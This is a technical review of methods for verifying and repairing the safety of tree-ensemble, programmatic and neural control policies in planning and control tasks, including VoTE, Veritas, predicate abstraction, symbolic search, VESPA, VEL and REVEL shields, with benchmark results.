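With x = 5, v = −3 and a = 1, for example, Angel may not subtract, but she can add three times to bring v up to 0. The algorithm obtains these conditions by solving the differential equation and simplifying the result, without simulating any runs. When several actions are safe, Angel can choose among them to serve other goals. A train controller, for example, might save fuel while the envelope keeps it within the speed limit.

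Loops are the difficult part because the algorithm has to guess an invariant for each one and then check it. Kabra and colleagues prove that every game has a largest possible envelope, which permits everything a winning controller could do. Their practical algorithm may return a smaller one, since its conditions may describe only some of the winning states. But the restricted form of these conditions makes it possible to check in polynomial time whether a given controller stays inside the envelope.

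A person mainly has to write the game, which means describing the physics, the available actions and everything the environment might do. If the automatically guessed loop invariants are too weak, the envelope may be too narrow to be useful, and someone then has to supply a better invariant or reformulate the game.

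## Finite-state environments and tree ensembles

Most state variables so far have been positions, speeds and angles. In planning problems, they are more often whole numbers within fixed limits, such as the number of packages in a depot or the place of a block in a stack. Safety is then decidable because the environment has finitely many states, which rules out the unlimited counters used in the undecidability proof by Schilling and colleagues. A verifier can follow every transition from the allowed initial states, record the states it reaches, and stop when it finds no new ones.

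The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ states, which a computer checking a million per second can cover in under three hours. With twenty such variables, the same computer would need about three million years. Practical methods therefore avoid checking states one at a time.

A much reduced version of a real benchmark will serve as the example. A depot has seven storage racks, x of them are occupied, and the depot must never be full. One or none are occupied at the start. The policy is a small tree:

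```
if x < 4      then accept a delivery   (x rises by 1 or 2)
else if x < 6 then ship a part         (x falls by 1)
else               accept a delivery   (x rises to 7)
```

The environment determines whether one or two parts arrive. The last line is the kind of mistake a tree can learn through imitation when its training runs never include six occupied racks.

### Adding up trees

The policies in this line of work are mostly tree ensembles whose leaves each hold one score for every action. Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), give an example with three trees and two actions. In the state v₁ = 4, v₂ = 7, v₃ = 2, the first tree tests v₁ < 3, v₂ < 4 and v₃ < 3, gets the answers no, no and yes, and arrives at a leaf with the scores [6, 1]. The other two trees contribute [5, 8] and [1, 5]:

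> [6, 1] + [5, 8] + [1, 5] = [12, 14]

The second action wins by two points. The winner is the action with the higher total score, which may not be the one most trees prefer. If the third leaf held [4, 5] instead, two of the three trees would still prefer the second action, but the first would win 15 to 14.

Most tree ensembles are either random forests, which train each tree on a random part of the data and average the results, or gradient-boosted trees, which train each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. After training, a verifier can treat both as sums of trees.

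With a single tree, finding out whether the policy ever picks a given action in a given box of states means checking each leaf once. With a sum, the verifier has to find one leaf in every tree such that all the leaves share a state and the totals come out right. This is NP-hard, because a sum of small trees can encode any logic puzzle of the following kind. Take yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three conditions holds. One clause becomes one tree:

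```
clause:  a = 1 or b = 0 or c = 1
tree:    if a = 1 then 1
         else if b = 0 then 1
         else if c = 1 then 1
         else 0
```

If m such trees supply the score of action 1, and action 2 has a fixed score of m − 0.5, then action 1 wins in some state exactly when some choice of values satisfies all m clauses. A method that could verify every ensemble quickly would therefore also solve every such satisfiability problem quickly, and no known method does that.

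### How large an ensemble a verifier can handle

An ensemble of B trees of depth d has B·2^d leaves but up to 2^(d·B) combinations of one leaf per tree. For 25 trees of depth 10, that is 25,600 leaves and about 10⁷⁵ combinations. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that tries a quick bound over the leaves before it searches the combinations. It adds up the smallest leaf value of every tree to get a lower bound on the output, and the largest to get an upper bound. These bounds are sound and take one pass over the leaves, but they are often too loose to prove the property. In that case, VoTE goes through the trees one at a time, tracks the box of inputs that reach all the leaves chosen so far, and backtracks as soon as the box is empty.

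Their test case was a predictor with six inputs that estimates whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. VoTE checked whether the prediction stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.05 around each of 3,000 test points. For random forests of depth 10, this took 56 seconds with 20 trees and 286 seconds with 25. At depth 20, 25 trees took 42 minutes. When the researchers retrained that forest on noisy data to make it more robust, the check took almost 15 hours, apparently because the noise had extended branches that used to end early. Gradient-boosted ensembles of the same size were much faster to check. One with 25 trees of depth 15, trained on the clean data, took under nine minutes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the method practical for low-dimensional data with up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20.

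*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a tool that searches for the highest total instead of listing all the combinations. It picks one leaf per tree, in order. For each partial selection, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the best score still compatible with the selection in each remaining tree. This sum is never lower than any total the selection can lead to, so if Veritas always extends the selection with the highest sum, the first one it completes has the maximum total. If stopped early, Veritas still returns an upper bound on the maximum, and a variant of the search provides a lower bound.

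A bound is often enough to answer a question about a policy. To find out whether "brake" can score highest anywhere in a box, the tool maximises the score of "brake" minus the best score among the other actions. Once the upper bound on this difference drops below zero, "brake" cannot score highest anywhere in the box. The calculation has to include all the other actions together, because "brake" may beat "go" in some states and "turn" in others without ever beating both at once. Devos, Cascioli and Davis point out in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (2024) that earlier tools could handle only two classes at a time and compared them pair by pair.

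Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on thousands of random questions about ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8, allowing 30 seconds for each question. On three of four data sets, the gap between the two bounds was at most half the upper bound in over 95% of cases. On the fourth, this held in 69% of cases. The gap widened with both the number and the depth of the trees. Having many inputs was less of a problem when the question concerned a small neighbourhood. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and ensembles of 50 trees of depth 5, Veritas could prove its answer optimal in 99% of cases, whereas VoTE has difficulty with inputs of this size. However, each of these questions concerns a single prediction, and a closed-loop proof requires answering many of them.

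### Grouping states by a few facts

Predicate abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping those with the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. In the depot, the verifier can start with one predicate, "x = 7", which sorts the eight states into two groups, 0 to 6 and 7. It then draws an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second.

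The policy would accept a delivery with six racks occupied, so an arrow leads from the starting group to the bad one. This is a false alarm, because no run ever reaches six. The verifier detects this when it tries to reproduce the path from a real starting state, and it adds the predicate "x ≥ 6" to separate state 6 from the rest of its group. Now there are three groups: 0 to 5, 6, and 7. From any state between 0 and 5, the policy reaches 5 at most, so no arrow leaves the first group and the policy is safe for all time. The refinement has therefore produced an inductive invariant, the group 0 to 5.

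Classical predicate abstraction draws an arrow for every action the environment allows. Here it would draw one from the first group to the second, because the environment allows a delivery when five racks are occupied, and the proof would fail. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) draws only the arrows that the policy can take. For each candidate arrow, a solver must decide whether the policy picks the required action in at least one suitable state. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of new predicates. A path can now also be false because the policy picks a different action in the state actually reached, even though the environment would permit the next move there.

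The method works however the policy is written, as long as some solver can answer the questions about arrows. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, replaces the neural-network solver with Veritas. Veritas accepts only separate limits on each variable, but an arrow involves conditions that link variables, such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues turn these conditions into extra trees. For every pair of values that violates the condition, such as x = 1 and y = 3, they add a tree that lowers the score of the action being checked so much that the policy cannot choose it there. If the policy still chooses the action, the condition must hold. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions involve only a few.

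They ran the method on these planning tasks, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy:

- Blocksworld, in which the policy rearranges stacks of blocks. In the "cost-aware" version it also sees variables that encode what each action costs.
- Transport, in which a truck moves packages. A second version adds a variable that counts the packages to the left of the truck.
- Beluga, the original of the depot example, based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in one order, the factory requests them in another, and at least one storage rack must stay free.
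- Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with real-valued sensor readings, which has to avoid obstacles.

Every ensemble was trained to imitate a neural network. In the planning tasks with whole numbers, the researchers trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees with depths between 4 and 15, discarded those that failed in simulation, and kept the one with the highest reward, choosing the smaller in a tie. The chosen ensembles nearly always picked the same action as the network and earned about the same reward, except in Beluga, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to learn.

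Apart from one Transport policy, all the ensembles in these tasks were faster to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. Several took seconds when the proof for the network was still unfinished after 12 hours. These results compare pairs of policy and solver, because the trees were verified with Veritas and the networks with Marabou, a network verifier. Replacing Veritas with Z3 or the optimiser Gurobi made the same proofs for the trees take at least ten times as long, except on the smallest Blocksworld tasks, where Gurobi was about as fast.

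Jain and colleagues also translated the ensembles for nuXmv, a general model checker with several methods. Its own version of predicate abstraction, which builds the groups explicitly, ran out of memory on every task. Some of its other methods were competitive with the new approach, and a few beat it when the policy could choose only actions possible in the current state.

nuXmv solved none of the Turtlebot problems. Jain and colleagues had replaced the robot's nonlinear sensor equations with an over-approximation that allows a range of outcomes. For a safe network, verification time didn't grow with the distance to the nearest obstacle, because the same few predicates were enough at every distance. The researchers also trained ensembles to imitate a network that drives into walls, but the ensembles were safe because they turned the robot away at the last step. The researchers attributed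 this to coincidence.

In these benchmarks, a policy is unsafe only if a run enters a bad state before reaching the goal. A policy that moves the same block back and forth forever would therefore count as safe, although the term used, "reach-avoid", suggests that it must also reach the goal. Jain and colleagues measured how often the policies reach the goal, but only in simulation.

### Storing sets of states in decision diagrams

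Symbolic search computes the reachable set exactly. In the depot, it starts with the set {0, 1}, which leads to {1, 2, 3} and then to {2, 3, 4, 5}. The next step adds no new states, so the reachable set is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The policy is safe because this set contains no unsafe state.

With billions of states, the verifier can't list the members of such sets. A binary decision diagram stores a set as a series of questions about binary digits. In binary, the numbers from 0 to 7 have a fours digit, a twos digit and a ones digit, and this is the diagram for the reachable set of the depot:

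```
if the fours digit is 0      then in the set
else if the twos digit is 0  then in the set
else                              not in the set
```

Two tests describe the six states without using the ones digit. A binary decision diagram looks like a decision tree, but identical parts appear only once and several branches can lead to them, so a small diagram can describe an enormous set. For a fixed order of the digits, every set has exactly one reduced diagram, so the verifier can tell immediately whether a step has added any states. However, building a diagram can be very hard, and some sets have no small diagram.

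To follow the policy, the verifier needs one diagram per action, describing the states in which the policy chooses that action. Schubert and Höller build these diagrams in two ways.

One method walks through all the trees together and keeps track of the current box, as VoTE does. Once the winning action is certain, it adds the whole box to that action's diagram, sometimes before reaching the last leaf. In one example, the first action leads by 13 points with two trees left, and the second can close the gap by at most 7 points in one tree and 5 in the other, so the walk can stop. With a simpler test that bounds each action's total separately, the walk would have to continue, because the test gives the first action at least 10 points and the second at most 12.

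The other way turns each tree into an algebraic decision diagram, whose leaves hold scores instead of "in" or "not in". The verifier adds the diagrams together, replaces each list of scores with the winning action, and extracts one set per action.

Both constructions describe the policy in every state, including those it never visits, and building these descriptions usually took far longer than the search. Schubert and Höller therefore tried an incremental version of the second construction. At each step, it works out the policy's choices only for the states just reached and lets the diagrams take any convenient form for all other states. In the depot, this version would never need to work out what the tree does when six racks are occupied.

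They tested all versions on the whole-number tasks of Jain and colleagues, with the same limits on time and memory. The table gives some of the results, in seconds. A dash means the method hit one of the limits, and "full" is the faster of the two constructions that cover every state. GB stands for gradient boosting and RF for random forest.

| Task and policy | Trees | Depth limit | Incremental | Full | Predicate abstraction |
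|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 4, ten policies | 5–20 | 4–8 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 2–7 |
| Blocksworld 6, cost-aware GB | 20 | 8 | 138 | — | 3,153 |
| Blocksworld 6, cost-aware RF | 10 | 10 | 12 | 430 | 2,118 |
| Blocksworld 8, GB without costs | 30 | 8 | 1,459 | — | 12,140 |
| Blocksworld 8, RF without costs | 30 | 15 | — | 4,339 | — |
| Transport, GB | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1,075 |
| Transport, RF | 20 | 15 | — | 3,472 | — |
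| Beluga 6, RF | 20 | 6 | 4 | — | 26 |

The incremental version settled 27 of 30 policies and predicate abstraction settled 26, so the incremental version's advantage is mainly speed. The method that walks through the boxes settled 25, including two large random forests that neither of those methods could settle. The full version with algebraic diagrams settled 20 and was the first to run out of memory.

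All the settled policies were safe except the gradient-boosted policy for Transport, which can fail after a single step. No method could settle one policy for the largest Blocksworld task, an ensemble of 20 trees of depth 8. For this policy, the incremental search could rule out only failures within 28 steps, while proofs for other policies in the same task took up to 79 steps.

These methods are complete in principle because they work on finitely many states, but they often run out of time. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (2026), Cascioli, Jain and colleagues found this when they tried to verify ensembles they had repaired.

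### When the environment has known probabilities

A yes-or-no answer is of little use if every policy can fail through bad luck. Suppose shipping a part fails one time in ten and another part arrives instead, so x rises by 1. The depot can now fill up, and it's more useful to know how likely that is.

Probabilistic model checking computes such numbers exactly, up to rounding, instead of estimating them from simulated runs. Without a policy, the environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several next states with known probabilities. A fixed policy removes the choice of action and leaves a Markov chain. Let p_k(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. It is 1 if s is bad. For every other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

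> p_{k+1}(s) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, s′) · p_k(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Suppose that deliveries of one and two parts are equally likely and that three racks are occupied. The depot can fill up within three steps in only one way. Two parts arrive (probability 0.5), the shipment goes wrong (0.1), and the policy then accepts a delivery with six racks occupied. The probability is 0.05. Over unlimited time it rises to 1, because every run keeps returning to states from which this can happen. The mistake in the last line of the tree was harmless before and is now the cause of every failure.

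PRISM and Storm are the best-known tools for this kind of calculation. The user can add the tests of a tree policy to the model as conditions on its actions, and the tool then builds only the states that the policy can reach, which may be a small part of the environment. Memory is still a tight limit when the tool stores states individually, since a single list of probabilities for a billion states takes 8 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. Both tools can instead use algebraic decision diagrams, which save the most memory when many states have the same probability of failure.

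*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) also uses a form of decision diagram, but after the calculation, to make automatically constructed controllers easier to understand. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends predicate abstraction to environments with known probabilities, though for neural networks rather than tree ensembles.

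## Using the verifier while the policy is being trained

Most trained policies fail verification, even when they do well in tests. König and colleagues extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of them, they found real runs that fail. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 neural networks to steer an agent around obstacles and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 test runs, but a network verifier found situations in which each would choose a dangerous action.

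If a policy fails verification, a developer can train another from scratch and hope that it passes, but every attempt requires a full training run and a full verification. Several methods use what the verifier found instead. Some retrain or repair the policy where the proof failed. Others express the violation as a number and adjust the policy until that number is zero. A developer can also leave the policy unproved and guard it with a shield.

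### Why a high score doesn't settle the matter

In cart-pole, a policy earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, so the reward covers the safety requirement completely. Even so, a policy with a nearly perfect score can still fail verification. König and colleagues tested the six policies mentioned earlier. Three were VIPER trees, and three came from SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to imitate. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500 points over 30 runs, but none passed verification for 200 steps, and the proof for one ended after 27.

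Average test results can miss rare failures. For the VIPER tree that fails from 12 in 100 million starting states, 1,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

König and colleagues trained new VIPER trees instead of using those of Bastani and colleagues. Their requirement is also stricter, because the cart has to stay within 2.4 units of the centre, whereas the original proof concerned only the pole.

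### Retraining from the states where the proof fails

VESPA, the method König and colleagues propose, alternates between verification and training:

1. The verifier propagates sets of states through the tree, cutting them at its tests, and records which actions each set went through. It stops at the first step at which a set leaves the safe region.
2. The algorithm takes the part of the set that lies outside the safe region and runs the environment's equations backwards, undoing the recorded actions one by one. The result is an earlier region from which the policy runs into trouble.
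3. Training continues with half of the runs starting in such regions and the other half starting as usual.
4. The verifier checks the new tree. For cart-pole, the algorithm keeps it if the proof reaches at least as far as before. Otherwise it discards the new tree and trains the old one again with a different random seed.

The second stage is necessary because the policy can't learn anything from a state in which the failure has already happened. Once a car has hit a wall, no action can help, and one step earlier it may already have been going too fast to stop. Ten steps earlier, braking might still have worked. König and colleagues go back ten steps for cart-pole and all 200 steps to the start for Mountain Car, because whether the car reaches the top depends heavily on its first few swings.

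Each region supplies the starts for an equal share of training runs, however small the region is. Ordinary training might never sample a region that contains one in ten million starts. The runs with ordinary starts keep the tree from getting worse at what it already does well.

König and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples matter by comparing VESPA with a baseline that differs only in where training runs begin. The baseline starts every run in the usual way but still uses the verifier to decide which trees to keep. All the initial trees came from SYMPOL and had a depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves.

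| Task and measure | Before | VESPA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps, of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean return, of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that hit the memory limit, of 48 | – | 40 | 26 |
| Mountain Car: mean share of start strips proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain Car: runs ending with a full proof, of 60 | 0 | 53 | 46 |
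| Mountain Car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

No cart-pole run reached a proof for all 200 steps. Most ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the averages are lower bounds. VESPA's advantage appeared early, with an average of at least 85.1 steps after two rounds. The baseline took ten rounds to reach that average. Among 48 pairs of runs that began with the same tree and random seed, VESPA was ahead in 26 and behind in 5 after three rounds. By the end, it was ahead in 14 and behind in 2. The other 32 were equal or impossible to rank, mostly because both runs had hit the memory limit.

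The proofs became longer, but the mean return fell from 496 to 423. The median was still 492, so a minority of the trees became much worse. König and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training runs in the loop end at step 200, whereas the return is counted over 500 steps. Each point is one step without a failure, so some of the new trees drop the pole or leave the track earlier than before. A developer who needs 500 safe steps would have to train for 500, even if the verifier can't check that many.

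The number of verified steps also depends on the verifier's precision. In a separate test, the researchers divided the starting states that led to the first alarm into 16 parts. In 16 of 21 cases, every part got past the step where the original alarm had occurred. Many alarms therefore come too early, and a tree with more verified steps could be safer or just easier to analyse. König and colleagues argue that the regions are still useful for training, because training from them worked better than training without them.

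Mountain Car gives clearer results. The policy has to reach the top within 200 steps from every start position in the standard environment, and the verifier checks these positions strip by strip. None of the initial trees passed. Nearly all the alarms were real. In a check with wider strips, simulation found runs that missed the goal for 98.6% of the strips without a proof. Where both methods ended with a proof, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds on average and the baseline needed 2.7.

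The baseline did well too, which means much of the improvement comes from training longer and keeping the tree with the best verification result. The 60 runs also start from only six distinct policies, each in a full version and a pruned version without redundant branches. With the pruned trees, 26 of 30 VESPA runs and 25 of 30 baseline runs ended with a proof. With the full trees, the numbers were 27 and 21. The counterexamples probably help, but there is only modest evidence that they increase the number of runs that end with a safe policy.

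For cart-pole, eleven rounds of retraining take only 1.1 million simulated steps in total, compared with 50 million for the original training. Verifying each tree takes a median of three minutes on an Nvidia H200 data-centre processor, or about half an hour for a run with all eleven rounds.

### Repairing individual decisions

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour everywhere. For tree ensembles in planning tasks, Cascioli and colleagues change only the decisions that cause failures and leave the rest of the policy as close to the original as possible.

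An unsafe run may contain dozens of harmless decisions, so the first task is to find the decision that caused the failure. Cascioli and colleagues call a state safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there. A fault is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the depot from the previous section started with six occupied racks, accepting a delivery would be a fault, because shipping a part would have kept the depot safe.

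One method looks for unsafe runs by fuzzing: it simulates many random runs and steers chance events towards failure. It then identifies the faults in the unsafe runs and repairs the policy. When fuzzing finds no new faults, a verifier checks the repaired policy. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, the method uses that run to identify faults and repair the policy again.

The repair changes the scores in the leaves. In the earlier example with three trees, the second action wins by 14 points to 12. If that choice is a fault, the repair has to shift the totals by slightly more than two points, for instance by lowering the second action's score in one leaf from 8 to 5.9. For many faults at once, the method solves an optimisation problem:

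The optimisation problem is to minimise the sum of |new score − old score| over all leaves and actions, such that in every faulty state some other permitted action has a higher total than the faulty one.

"Some other" involves a choice among actions, so the problem contains yes-or-no variables as well as numeric ones. It stays manageable because only one leaf per tree matters for each faulty state. Sometimes the problem has no solution. For example, there may be only two actions, and two faulty states may reach the same leaf in every tree, but one state rules out the first action and the other rules out the second. In that case, the method adds a small tree that separates the two states and tries again.

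Other states that reach a changed leaf also get the new scores. This can repair similar faults that fuzzing never found, but it can also change decisions that were fine. To measure the effect, Cascioli and colleagues compared the method with penalty trees, which correct the same faults but leave all other states unchanged. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The researchers tested on new start states, except in Blocksworld and Beluga, where they could use every possible start state.

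| Task | Unsafe starts, before | After repair | With penalty trees | Runs reaching the goal, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 8, without costs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Blocksworld 8, cost-aware | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 |
| Beluga 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Beluga 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Delivery truck, one-way line | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
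| Car following another car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

The repairs carried over to other states. In Beluga 5, correcting 2,574 faults one at a time left every start unsafe, while changing the leaves removed all the failures. The repaired policies usually reached the goal at least as often as before, because a run that fails can't reach the goal. In Blocksworld, however, they avoided failure by going in circles and didn't reach the goal.

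A verifier proved the final policy safe in 6 of the 21 task versions in the results table, including the first Blocksworld policy and both Beluga policies shown here. In most of the others, it ran out of memory or reached the limit of 12 hours per attempt. Fuzzing found most of the faults. Without the verifier, the loop produced equally safe policies in all but one task, where the verifier found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed. In this method, the verifier is mainly needed to confirm that the finished policy is safe.

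The repair usually takes seconds, but it can take much longer when there are many conflicting faults. For Beluga 5, the optimisation took 45 hours and added 19 trees to an ensemble that started with 20. For Beluga 6, it timed out.

### Training on the size of the violation

VESPA and the fault repairs both need specific states to correct, and a false alarm may not provide any. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, get round this by training the policy against the verifier's enclosures. Their tool, VEL, computes a loss, a number that measures how far the enclosures violate the requirement:

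```
requirement a·s <= b:     loss = a·s - b, or 0 if that is negative
two requirements, "and":  loss = the larger of the two losses
two requirements, "or":   loss = the smaller of the two losses
set of states:            loss = the largest loss of any state in it
whole run:                loss = the largest loss of any set in the run
```

If the policy also has to reach a goal, any part of the last set that lies outside the goal region adds to the loss. When the total loss is zero, every enclosed state meets the requirement, which proves the policy correct. Reaching zero means eliminating both real failures and false alarms. The enclosures also cover the motion between two readings, which is never observed in ordinary reinforcement learning.

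For example, in the small system with the deviation x, a verifier that doesn't cut its sets at the threshold encloses the states after two steps in the interval from −0.975 to 1.2. The limit is 1, so the loss is 0.2, although the policy is safe. If the size of the correction is c instead of 0.3, the upper end of the interval becomes 0.45 + 2.5c, and the loss is 2.5c − 0.55 when that is positive. Reducing c to 0.2 lowers the upper end to 0.95 and the loss to zero, so the same imprecise verifier can now prove the policy safe for two steps.

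The new policy is easier to prove safe but has a narrower safety margin. The machine recovers from any deviation below 0.6 with corrections of 0.3, but only from deviations below 0.4 with corrections of 0.2. Training on this loss rewards any change that shrinks the enclosures, even when the change doesn't make the system safer.

In a realistic case, there is no simple formula for the loss, because the verifier is a large piece of software that does not supply gradients. Wang and Zhu estimate the direction of improvement by trial. They change the program's numbers θ slightly in a random direction ω, run the verifier, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare:

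> estimated gradient = (1/N) · Σₖ [L(θ + νωₖ) − L(θ − νωₖ)]/ν · ωₖ

Here L is the loss, ν is a small step size and N is the number of random directions. In the small system, c = 0.31 gives a loss of 0.225 and c = 0.29 gives 0.175, so the algorithm lowers c. Every update needs two verifications per direction, so the method works only if verification is fast.

The programs in VEL consist of if-statements with linear formulas, found beforehand by a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Here is one for an oscillator that has to reach a target region without touching an obstacle:

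```
if 28.33*x1 + 4.23*x2 + 4.16 >= 0
    then force = 6.79*x1 - 8.56*x2 + 0.35
    else force = 11.01*x1 - 13.50*x2 + 8.71
```

The program succeeded in extensive simulations, but the verifier could not prove that it always reaches the target within 120 steps. The enclosures kept growing and ended up larger than the target region.

VEL replaces the abrupt switch of the if-statement with a weighted mix of the two formulas. Far from the boundary, one formula gets almost all the weight, and exactly on the boundary they get equal weight. This makes the program smooth, so the verifier can pass a Taylor model through it without splitting it. The proof covers the mixed version, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to run that version instead of the plain if-statement a person would read.

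Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 control tasks and ended with a proved program for each. Seven of the programs passed at the first attempt, so only the other seven test the training method:

| Task | Final verification | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| B1, a small nonlinear test system | 27.3 s | 86.6 s |
| B5, a small nonlinear test system | 0.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Oscillator with obstacle | 1.7 s | 25.7 s |
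| Quadrotor | 2.2 s | 16.5 s |
| Unicycle car | 0.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, unlimited time | 0.9 s | 150.9 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 s | 196.0 s |

For the cart on a spring, the whole process took about 175 times as long as the final verification. This was practical because each verification took less than a second. If each took three minutes, as in VESPA's cart-pole experiments, 175 of them would take almost nine hours.

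The proofs for the cart on a spring, the oscillator and a pendulum hold for unlimited time. As in toy Pong, they rely on showing that every run starting in a small region around the target stays safe throughout the time span and is back in that region at the end.

The loss includes the safety limits and the goal but not the reward, so the updates can worsen other qualities, such as low energy use. The paper doesn't compare rewards before and after the updates. It also doesn't compare the method with simply training for longer. For VESPA, that comparison showed how much of the improvement came from other causes. The updates can get stuck at a loss above zero, although this did not happen in the 14 tasks.

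*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022) describes a tool called Marvel in almost the same words and appears to be an earlier version of this work.

### Guarding a neural network with a verified program

All the methods so far produce a single verified policy that runs on its own. A shield lets the developer keep a neural network and its performance, but the network then has to run together with a verified program. Zhu and colleagues built their shields after training, so the network could still cause accidents while it was learning, which is a danger on a real robot but not in a simulator.

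*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presented REVEL, which keeps the system safe during training too. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the network acts if its action is sure to keep the state inside the program's invariant, and otherwise the program acts.

Suppose the invariant in the small system is the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 and the program is the same tree as before. If the deviation is 0.4 and the network proposes a correction of +0.1, the next deviation would be 0.7. That is outside the invariant, so the tree's correction of −0.3 applies instead and the deviation falls to 0.3.

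Training can change the network thousands of times without requiring a new proof, because only the program needs to be verified. Verifying the network at each stage would be far too slow. Anderson and colleagues report that the leading tools of the time failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour.

A fixed shield has a drawback, though. If it is too cautious, it overrules good actions, and the network learns nothing from the steps at which the program acted in its place. REVEL therefore improves the program as well, by repeating three operations:

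1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current program, and put the two together under the rule above.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning while the program guards it.
3. **Project.** Fit a new program to the improved policy, allowing only programs that come with a safety proof. Then compute the new invariant.

The program is a list of linear formulas, each applying to one region of the state space. To refine it, the projection divides a region in two with a straight cut and fits a new formula on each side. To adjust a formula, the algorithm first finds a range of coefficients around the current ones within which every formula is provably safe. It then changes the coefficients slightly to imitate the network more closely, and moves them back into the range if they fall outside it. Because it computes a new range after each step, it doesn't have to compute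 the full set of safe formulas, which would be intractable.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks and updated the shield five times in each. For comparison they trained two algorithms without a verified shield. DDPG is a standard method, here with a penalty for unsafe states. CPO was designed for safe learning, but it limits only the average number of violations. The table lists some of the tasks, with the average number of violations per training run:

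| Task | Network training in REVEL | Shield updates in REVEL | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1,097 s | 56 s | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 1,292 s | 113 s | 92 | 9,906 |
| Mountain Car | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 0 | 4 |
| Car racing | 4,361 s | 15,892 s | 4,956 | 22 |
| Noisy road | 962 s | 12,793 s | 1,130 | 8,526 |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 935 s | 25,514 s | 107 | 0 |

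DDPG and CPO each violated the requirement in eight of the ten tasks. REVEL rules out such violations by construction, to the extent that the model is correct. It did about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks. In four tasks, it also beat a version of itself that never updated the shield, by a wide margin on the noisy road and in Mountain Car. In the cruise control task, the version with the fixed shield slowed down early and stayed far behind the lead car, while REVEL closed the gap and braked later without crashing.

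Updating the shield took 87% of the training time on average, excluding cruise control and the pendulum, which have simple safety requirements. On the noisy road in two dimensions, updating the shield took about seven hours, while updating the network took 16 minutes.

REVEL also requires a handwritten initial program that is already provably safe and a handwritten model that bounds the environment's worst-case behaviour. Anderson and colleagues built these models from linear pieces, with upper and lower bounds on terms such as sines. Their theory describes safety for unlimited time, but in the experiments they guaranteed it only for a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant.

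In his doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, Anderson (2023) acknowledges that REVEL is hard to apply to complex environments and presents two alternatives with weaker guarantees. The first learns a model of the environment during training instead of requiring one in advance, but it ensures safety only with high probability. The second uses neural networks to enforce safety, which lets it handle larger problems but weakens the guarantee further.

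### Switching the shield on only where it is needed

A shield also takes computing time after training because it has to check every action, and the time depends on what it has to compute. The simple shields of Zhu and colleagues slowed their systems by at most 21 per cent. Corsi and colleagues used a more general shield that checks each action against 1,000 logical formulas. In a simple navigation task called Particle World, it made the system 31 to 40 times slower than the network alone. Most of that computation was unnecessary, since the shield changed fewer than 9 per cent of the actions on average.

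They therefore worked out in advance where the network needs no supervision. The policy here is a neural network, but the procedure would also work for a program:

1. A sampling algorithm divides the space of possible inputs into regions and keeps dividing until each region looks either safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou, the network verifier, checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a dangerous decision in one, that region counts as unsafe.
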